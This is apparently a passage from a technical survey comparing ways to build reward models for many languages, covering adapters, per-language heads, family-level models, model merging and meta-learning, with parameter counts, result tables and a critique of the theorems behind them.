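A rank-16 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million. In Llama 3.1 8B, rank-16 adapters for all the attention and feed-forward matrices have about 42 million parameters in total. Adapters for 23 languages would add almost 1 billion parameters, or 1.9 GB. With the base model, they would take up about 18 GB, so the developer could keep all of them in memory during online training.

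In return, each language's $BA$ can change a matrix in the base model in at most $r$ independent directions. This may be enough if preferences differ between languages in only a few ways, such as how formal an answer should be, but it is less likely to be enough if the base model handles the language poorly.

Researchers have used adapters to build several reward models on one base model, though apparently not a separate one for each language. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a design in which each adapter has its own output layer, and differences between their scores indicate how uncertain the prediction is. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) reports that LoRA alone did not work well for reward models, because the base model had never learned to predict rewards. A developer might therefore do better to train a shared reward model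 on all the languages first, then add adapters for individual languages. Languages in which the shared model already does well might not need one.

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) describes the closest design to per-language adapters. Each user has a reward-model adapter, but all users share one of its two matrices. The change for user $i$ is

$$\Delta\Theta_i = B W_i$$

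where $B$ captures what users' preferences have in common and $W_i$ captures what is particular to one user. With languages in place of users, Basque pairs would train Basque's own $W_i$, while pairs in every language would train $B$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, rank 16 and 23 languages, sharing $B$ reduces the total from about 3.0 million adapter parameters to 1.6 million. The larger benefit would probably be for languages with little data, since they would have fewer parameters of their own to learn.

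The evidence on language-specific adapters comes from tasks other than reward modeling. In machine translation, *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports that these adapters were competitive with full fine-tuning when they had enough capacity and were trained from the start. Results conflict in the earlier studies it cites on how well LoRA works for languages. Switching to the right adapter for each language preserved performance, but merging the adapters into one reduced it to nearly zero. The memory saving therefore depends on software that can select, load and cache many adapters.

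*Incremental Multilingual Text2Cypher with Adapter Combination* (2026) combines English, Spanish and Turkish adapters in a model that turns questions into database queries. One version gives each adapter a fixed weight of one third. Another uses a small network to set the weights for each question, for example 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. A reward model could weight adapters in this second way to score text that mixes languages, but every adapter would have to process the text before the network could set the weights, so scoring would become slower with each added language.

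### A separate output head for each language

A cheaper option is to give each language only its own last layer, often called a head. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, describes this layer as a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant. If the hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, a head has 4,097 parameters, and 23 heads have 94,231. The score in language $\ell$ is

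$$r_\ell(x,y) = w_\ell \cdot h(x,y) + b_\ell$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state from the shared network.

With a separate head for each language, a reward model can weight the same features differently in each one. In the earlier two-weight example, each head could learn its own weight for length. The languages would still share the rest of the network, where their gradients could conflict. Separate heads would also help little with a language that the base model handles poorly, and they would leave undetermined how score levels in one language compare with those in another.

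A new head may need more data than its small size suggests. With 100 preference pairs and 4,097 parameters, many different heads could rank every training pair correctly, and most of them might do badly on new pairs. To reduce this risk, the developer could start from a head trained on all the languages and penalize large changes to it.

Researchers have built reward models with several heads, but haven't divided the heads by language. ArmoRM, one of the models that *reward-lens* supports, has 19 outputs for different objectives and a gate that weights them. The efficient-ensemble study from 2024 also describes several heads on one network, all trained together with the network. Nobody seems to have compared per-language heads with separate or shared reward models.

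### One model for each language family

A developer could divide 23 languages into, say, five groups and train a reward model for each. Together, the five models would have 40 billion parameters and take up 80 GB. Closely related languages may interfere with one another less, but language families are an imperfect guide to which languages should share a model. The Indo-European family includes languages as different as French and Hindi, while Korean has no close relatives among the 23, so it would need its own model or a place in a group of unrelated languages.

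There seems to be no published test of family-level reward models. Aya Expanse used language families to group its policies. *UoB-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) tested family-based adapters on a smaller classification task, detecting emotions in text, with mixed results. In Moroccan Arabic, the family-based adapter scored 0.515, compared with 0.433 and 0.424 for two similar adapters. In Amharic, it scored 0.561, compared with 0.618 and 0.670 for the same alternatives. Detecting emotions differs from judging answers, so these results show only that grouping by family doesn't reliably help.

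### Merging separately trained models

A developer can also train one model per language and merge them, much as Cohere merged the Aya Expanse policies. The merged model takes up 16 GB. To add a language, the developer trains one more model and repeats the merge, but then has to test every language again.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made the closest comparison of merging with joint training, though they merged policies, not reward models. They fine-tuned Aya 23 8B separately on English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Russian, using a mixture of safety examples and general instructions, then merged the six models and compared the result with one model fine-tuned on all the languages.

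The experiment used a merging method called TIES, which discards the smallest parameter changes, finds the direction in which most models changed each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three models changed a parameter by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2, plain averaging would give about +0.07, while TIES would give +0.2. This keeps opposite changes from cancelling out, but it discards the third model's change to that parameter.

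The merged model's win rate against the original Aya 23 was up to 3.8 percentage points higher than the jointly trained model's, and its reduction in harmful answers was up to 6.6 points larger. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models improved the win rate by about 6 more points and the harm reduction by about 2. Aakanksha and colleagues see this as a sign of interference between languages. But those three languages are also more closely related and have more data than the other three, so the number of models may not be the cause.

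Merging can also hurt individual languages. In another experiment, Aakanksha and colleagues merged policies trained for safety with policies trained for general instructions, after DPO in several languages. English benefited least. One merging method made the English safety result 24.9% worse than joint training, and another lowered general performance in English by 14.5%. *Merge and Conquer* (2026), which uses merging to add languages to instruction-following models, reports a milder trade-off. Models merged for several languages improved in almost every language, but usually performed worse than models merged for one language.

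Researchers have merged reward models too, though not by language. *DogeRM* (2024) combines a reward model with models specialized in mathematics or code. This improved results on reward-model benchmarks and in best-of-16 sampling on school mathematics problems. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) combines a text reward model with a model that understands images. One of its methods, task arithmetic, subtracts a pretrained model's parameters from those of each fine-tuned version and adds the differences back together:

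$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_1(\theta_{\text{RM}} - \theta_0) + \lambda_2(\theta_{\text{other}} - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model, $\theta_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model, $\theta_{\text{other}}$ is the model with the other skill, and the $\lambda$ values set how much of each change to keep. A developer could try the same with an English reward model and a model adapted to Basque. This would require no Basque preference pairs, but both models would have to come from the same pretrained model.

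Merging reward models for different languages can combine scores on different scales, a problem that does not arise when merging policies. If two reward models differ only in their last layer, averaging those layers averages their scores. If the first model's scores vary three times as much as the second's, the first will decide most rankings on which they disagree. The developer should therefore put the models on a similar scale before merging them.

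### Meta-learning a starting point

Lin and colleagues find their shared initial parameters with a method called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML). Let $\mathcal{L}(\phi;\tau)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss in language $\tau$ for a reward model with parameters $\phi$. Ordinary joint training minimizes the average of this loss over the languages. MAML minimizes the average of

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\phi - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi;\tau);\,\tau\big)$$

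which is the loss after one training step of size $\alpha$ in each language.

Each round of meta-training has two stages:

1. **Inner update.** The algorithm samples several languages. For each one, it takes some preference pairs and makes a trial step from the current parameters: $\phi^{\tau} = \phi_t - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi_t;\tau)$.
2. **Outer update.** It computes the gradient at each set of trial parameters, using fresh pairs in the same language. It then returns to the starting parameters and moves them by the average of these gradients: $\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{\tau}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi^{\tau};\tau)$, where $B$ is the number of sampled languages and $\eta$ is the step size.

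This is a first-order approximation to MAML. It leaves out how the trial step depends on the starting parameters, which would require second derivatives to calculate.

A model with one parameter shows how the result differs from joint training. Suppose the loss is $2\phi^2$ in language A and $\frac{1}{2}(\phi-1)^2$ in language B, so the best values are 0 and 1. Joint training settles at 0.2, close to A's optimum because A's loss is steeper. With an inner step of 0.2, the first-order method settles at 0.5. The total loss there is higher before adaptation (0.63 against 0.40) but lower after one step in each language (0.10 against 0.21). The first-order method settles closer to B's optimum than joint training does because adaptation is faster in A.

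After meta-training, the developer trains the reward model on pairs from the target language with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues used only 100 pairs and trained for 100 steps of 40 pairs each, or about 40 passes through the data. Meta-training includes no target-language pairs, so these 100 are the reward model's only preference data in that language.

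### Results with 100 preference pairs

Lin and colleagues built their reward models from BLOOM 1.7B. For meta-training, they used Okapi preference data in four Romance languages, with 16,000 samples per language. They then used the reward models to train small Gemma 3 policies, with 270 million parameters, using GRPO.

The researchers compared the method with two baselines. The target-only baseline trained a separate reward model on only the 100 target-language pairs. The joint baseline trained on the same source languages as the meta-learning method, but without the inner update, and then adapted to the same 100 pairs. They also tested a DPO version, which applies meta-learning directly to the policy without a separate reward model. The table shows win rates in percent against the untrained policy.

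| Target language | Reward model: target-only | Reward model: joint | Reward model: meta-learned | DPO: target-only | DPO: joint | DPO: meta-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 49.1 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 53.8 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Catalan | 50.0 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| Romanian | 60.3 | 63.4 | 85.2 | 51.6 | 59.5 | 79.8 |
| Arabic | 50.7 | 59.3 | 76.9 | 53.7 | 61.1 | 75.4 |
| Slovak | 76.2 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 79.7 |
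| Indonesian | 48.7 | 44.2 | 82.1 | 49.0 | 63.6 | 76.9 |

The Romanian DPO figures are calculated from win rates that the researchers had adjusted for answer length.

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 33.4%, which matches the reward-model result in Indonesian, where meta-learning scored 33.4 percentage points higher than target-only training. The largest such difference for DPO in the table is 28.3 points, in Romanian. Meta-learning's advantage over joint training was much less consistent. With reward models, it was large in Romanian, Arabic and Indonesian, but at most 1.7 points in French, Catalan and Slovak, which is within the uncertainty of the results.

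The policy results do not isolate the effect of the reward model. The main description of the method treats supervised fine-tuning as an ordinary step, but the appendix describes meta-training for that step too, so the policy in the meta-learning runs started from a different point than in the target-only runs. The accuracy of the reward models is more direct evidence. In Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian, the meta-learned reward models were more accurate than the target-only models throughout adaptation, though in Slovak this barely improved the policy.

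Another weakness is that Lin and colleagues calculated win rates with a reward model of the same architecture as the one under test, trained on the full preference dataset. This model may share faults with the reward models that trained the policies, and no people compared the answers. The untrained Gemma policy was also easy to beat. In one Romanian example, it replied in English, while the policy trained with meta-learned DPO replied mostly in Romanian but with malformed phrases. A high win rate can therefore depend more on replying in the right language than on the quality of the reply.

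The meta-learned reward models kept an advantage over target-only training when given more target-language data. With 12,000 samples, their average win rate across French, Catalan and Romanian was 74.1%, compared with 72.1% for joint training and 65.2% for target-only training. With 40,000 samples, meta-learning averaged 77.0%, joint training 75.9% and target-only training 68.6%. Joint training beat meta-learning in French at both sizes. In a larger setup with BLOOM 7.1B and 8,000 samples, meta-learning beat target-only training by 9.5 to 16.4 points, but the researchers did not report a joint reward-model baseline. For DPO with that model and 40,000 samples, joint training beat meta-learning by 2 to 3 points in all three languages.

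Lin and colleagues also varied the source languages for DPO with BLOOM 7.1B, then adapted the model to French with 100 samples. Meta-training on Romance languages worked about as well as meta-training on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or on Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. This weakens the case for sharing only within a language family, although they tested only one target language and no reward models.

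The method adds little to the time and memory needed for training. Meta-training a BLOOM 7.1B reward model took 10 hours on one GPU, compared with 8 hours for joint training, and peak memory rose from 131.6 to 135.8 GB. Adapting the model to a language with 100 pairs took 15 minutes. At that rate, adapting it to 23 languages would take less than six hours. The researchers trained the BLOOM models with LoRA, so a developer could store an adapter for each language instead of 23 full reward models.

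### What the theorems cover

Lin and colleagues support the method with theorems about a simplified model. They assume that the reward is linear, $r_\phi(x,y) = \phi^\top\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a fixed list of features with bounded size. They make two further assumptions about the preference data:

- **Coverage.** Let $\Delta\psi$ be the features of the better answer minus those of the worse one. In every language, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\psi\,\Delta\psi^\top] \succeq \nu I$ for some $\nu > 0$. This means that the pairs must vary in every direction of the feature space. If both answers always had the same length, for example, the data could not reveal how much length matters.
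- **Bounded differences between languages.** The gradient in a single language may differ from the average gradient, but the mean squared difference is at most $\sigma^2$.

With a small enough inner step and enough training, the theorem bounds the expected distance between the learned starting point and the ideal one for the MAML objective by $2\alpha\sigma/m_M$, where $m_M$ measures how sharply the objective curves. The result covers only how well the algorithm optimizes this objective and does not show that a meta-learned reward model beats a separate or jointly trained one.

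The theorems that compare methods cover only DPO. Compared with target-only DPO, the predicted saving in adaptation steps is at least

$$\frac{1}{2\eta\mu}\ln\left(\frac{R\,\mu}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $R$ is how far the initial policy's loss is above the best possible loss in the target language, $\mu$ is a lower bound on the loss's curvature, and $\eta$ is the step size. The saving is positive when $R\mu > 2\sigma^2$. Meta-learning should therefore help most when the policy still has much to learn in the target language and the languages do not differ much from one another. Lin and colleagues note that the same argument applies to joint training.

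The proof derives this saving by calculating a sufficient number of steps for each method and subtracting one from the other. Target-only training might need far fewer steps than its calculated number, so the difference does not guarantee a real saving.

Compared with joint DPO, the predicted advantage is smaller and depends on the languages. It requires a small inner step and a shift in the starting point towards the plain average of the languages' best parameters. The one-parameter example meets the second condition, because MAML moved the starting point from 0.2 towards the average of 0.5, but real languages may not meet it.

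### What each design gives up

The next table compares the partly shared designs for 23 languages and an 8-billion-parameter base. Memory figures cover only the weights.

| Design | Memory | Main drawback | Tests on reward models split by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 adapters | About 18 GB | Limited changes for each language | None known |
| Per-language heads | About 16 GB | Cannot add missing language knowledge | None known |
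| Five family models | 80 GB | No transfer between groups | None known |
| Merged models | 16 GB | Possible losses in individual languages | None known |
| Meta-learning, then adaptation | About 18 GB with rank-16 adapters | Needs a separate adaptation step, and its advantage may shrink with more data | Target-only and joint training followed by adaptation |

Nobody seems to have tested any of these designs against both separate reward models and the kind of shared model developers would normally use. Lin and colleagues came closest, but their joint baseline wasn't trained on any target-language pairs until its final adaptation. An ordinary shared reward model would have those 100 pairs in its training mixture and would then score every language without further changes. Adding that model to the experiment would show whether the extra adaptation step is worthwhile.
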